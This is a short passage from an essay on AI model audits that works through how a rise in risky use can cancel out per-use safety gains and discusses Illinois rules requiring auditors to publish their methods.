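If an audit makes each use of a model 10% safer but people use the model for risky work 20% more often, total harm rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). The two effects cancel out when u = r ÷ (1 − r), where r is the reduction in harm per use and u is the growth in risky use. Risky use would have to grow by about 11% to offset a 10% reduction, and it would have to double to offset a 50% reduction. The extra use may also bring benefits, so more total harm wouldn't by itself prove that the audit was a mistake. But even a little misplaced trust can make a superficial audit harmful, which is a good reason to make auditors publish what they did not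 check.

An imperfect audit is easiest to justify when it improves the developer's work and nobody treats a pass as a guarantee. Illinois comes fairly close to meeting these conditions on paper, because its auditors must publish their methods and developers get no legal immunity. But if the reports published from 2028 onwards all find that developers have substantially complied, readers will have to judge from the methods and the redactions whether the developers were careful or the auditors were lenient.
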